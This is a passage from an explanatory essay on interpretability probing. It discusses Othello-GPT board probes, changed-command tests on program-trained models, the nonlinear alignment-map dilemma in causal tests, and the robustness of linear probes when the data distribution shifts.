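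If the vector also shows whose turn it is, each set of labels determines the other, so the two are equivalent for a test of sufficiency. It was therefore correct to conclude from the MLP's result that the vectors contained the board, but a mistake to infer from the linear probe's failure how the model stored it. A researcher who had tried only linear probes with the original labels might have concluded that the vectors did not contain the board.

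Nanda and colleagues suggest that the choice of label can make a representation look nonlinear in other cases too. Suppose a model that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

They also found that the board only partly explains the model's moves. From about halfway through a game, the model sometimes predicted moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. The model may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. But edits to the board worked even in late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

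### Changing what the commands mean

Even if a model uses the information in a vector, the probe may do some of the computation that turns that information into the label. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a test for this. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. Each program followed five examples of a starting grid and the grid the program should produce. The training text never showed the robot's position partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92% of new sets of examples.

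As the model wrote a program, probes used its vectors to predict where the robot would be after the commands so far, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A two-layer MLP scored 82.3%. But the vectors might have held only the starting grids and a list of those commands, in which case the MLP would have learned to run the program itself.

Jin and Rinard therefore changed the meanings of the commands. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, all five commands had new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They kept the same programs and stored vectors, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that. If the vectors held only a list of commands, a probe should be able to learn the new meanings about as well as the old ones. If the model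 had computed the robot's true state, the new probes should do worse.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

*Accuracy for the robot's current state, in percent, as a geometric mean over the three features.*

Every probe did best with the original meanings, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the vectors hold more than a list of commands. One version of the test swaps left and right, which mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could get the new position by reflecting the true one. A small gap is therefore expected even if the model did the computing. The other version gives larger gaps, but its task may be harder, since four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two originally.

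The largest gap was 12.4 points for the one-layer MLP and 6.2 for the two-layer MLP. For the robot's state two commands earlier, the two-layer MLP's gap was 2.3 points. The more powerful two-layer MLP could apparently do more of the computation itself, which suggests that the vectors hold a good record of the commands as well as some of the results. If that record and the starting grids are complete, the vectors contain enough information to determine the robot's state under any of the three sets of meanings.

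### Causal tests with unlimited maps

Interventions also have a capacity problem. Many causal tests check whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether two inputs are equal, and the researcher looks for the part of the network's vector that holds it. To do this, the researcher uses an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite the vector in new coordinates, some of which are set aside for the variable. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs and copies those coordinates from one run to the other. The inverse map converts the result back to the original coordinates, and the network finishes its computation. The network passes the test if its output usually matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

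Most studies use linear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is trivial without this restriction. If the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network that solves the task and any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different vectors, and that at every layer, each possible output can be produced from some vector.

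As in the argument about lossless representations, each vector identifies its input, so the map can compute the variable from the input even if the network never did. Copying the variable from another run usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input has. The inverse map can send that combination to any unused vector, including one that makes the later layers give the required output.

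Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, networks with random weights passed the causal test almost perfectly, even though they could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

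Testing on new examples can still expose a nonlinear map that performs the task's computation itself, but only if the test set differs from the training set in the right way. When Sutter and colleagues tested nonlinear maps on names that were not used in training, the maps did badly. Held-out examples with the original names did not reveal the problem. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

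This objection applies less to the edits to Othello-GPT. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's output match the algorithm. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, so the agreement between the edited boards and the model's predicted moves was not a product of their training. Nanda and colleagues used fixed directions, which makes it even less likely that the editing method did the computing.

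### The property or a correlate

A probe can also score well by using a feature that is only correlated with the label. Suppose a dataset is half past-tense sentences, 95% of them from news stories, and half present-tense sentences, 95% of them from recipes. If Z encodes only whether a sentence is about news or cooking, a probe for tense can still be 95% accurate. That result is correct for this dataset, where topic provides 0.71 bits of information about tense, but it doesn't show that Z encodes tense in general.

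A shifted test set can separate the two explanations. If news and recipes are each half past tense and half present tense in a new test set, the accuracy of a probe that relies on topic will fall to 50%, while a probe that reads tense should keep most of its accuracy. A fall does not show that Z lacks tense, because Z might contain both tense and topic, and the probe might have learned topic because it was easier to read. To check, the researcher can train a new probe on data in which topic and tense are unrelated. If the new probe succeeds, Z contains tense. A probe that does well on the shifted test set might still rely on another correlate of tense that the shift left in place.

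Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested several kinds of shift separately. They trained probes on four language models to judge whether a proposed answer to a medical exam question was correct. The training data were 400 textbook-style questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer. On new questions in the same style, linear probes averaged a ranking score of 0.775, where chance is 0.5.

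| What changed in the test set | Average drop in ranking score |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

A language model changed the style by rewriting the questions as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. The specialty result comes from separate probes, trained on seven specialties and tested on eight others. These small drops suggest that the probes were not relying mainly on textbook wording or on the vocabulary of particular diseases.

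On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions, the ranking scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the questions in MedQA's format made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because of how the exam's wrong answers were written. The probes may have learned to recognize the kind of wrong answer found in MedQA. Alternatively, the language models may answer fewer MedMCQA questions correctly, in which case a new probe trained on that dataset would also do poorly. The probes also tended to reject correct statements containing an explicit negation, which is a clearer sign that they relied partly on wording.

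A nonlinear probe can use more kinds of correlates, so its advantage could shrink or reverse when the data distribution shifts, as the MLP's did on the strictest split of the peptide data. Mishra and colleagues compared their linear probes with an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units. Across the four models and four writing styles, the MLP's ranking score was higher by 0.037 on average. The confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 cases, and Mishra and colleagues concluded that the MLP extracted no meaningful additional signal.

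That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. As they note elsewhere in the paper, overlapping intervals do not show that two scores are equal. Both probes were also tested on the same questions, so an interval for the difference between their scores would be more sensitive. The MLP was trained on only 800 labelled vectors, from a layer chosen because the linear probe did well there.

The simplest probe scores a vector by its position along the line between the average vector for correct answers and the average for wrong ones. It performed best on clinical notes, the hardest change of style, where it beat the ordinary linear probe by 0.07 on average, perhaps because the ordinary probe had fitted the textbook style too closely. The comparison with the MLP covered only changes of style, so it doesn't show whether the MLP's small lead would hold on MedMCQA, where the linear probes' scores fell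 the most.
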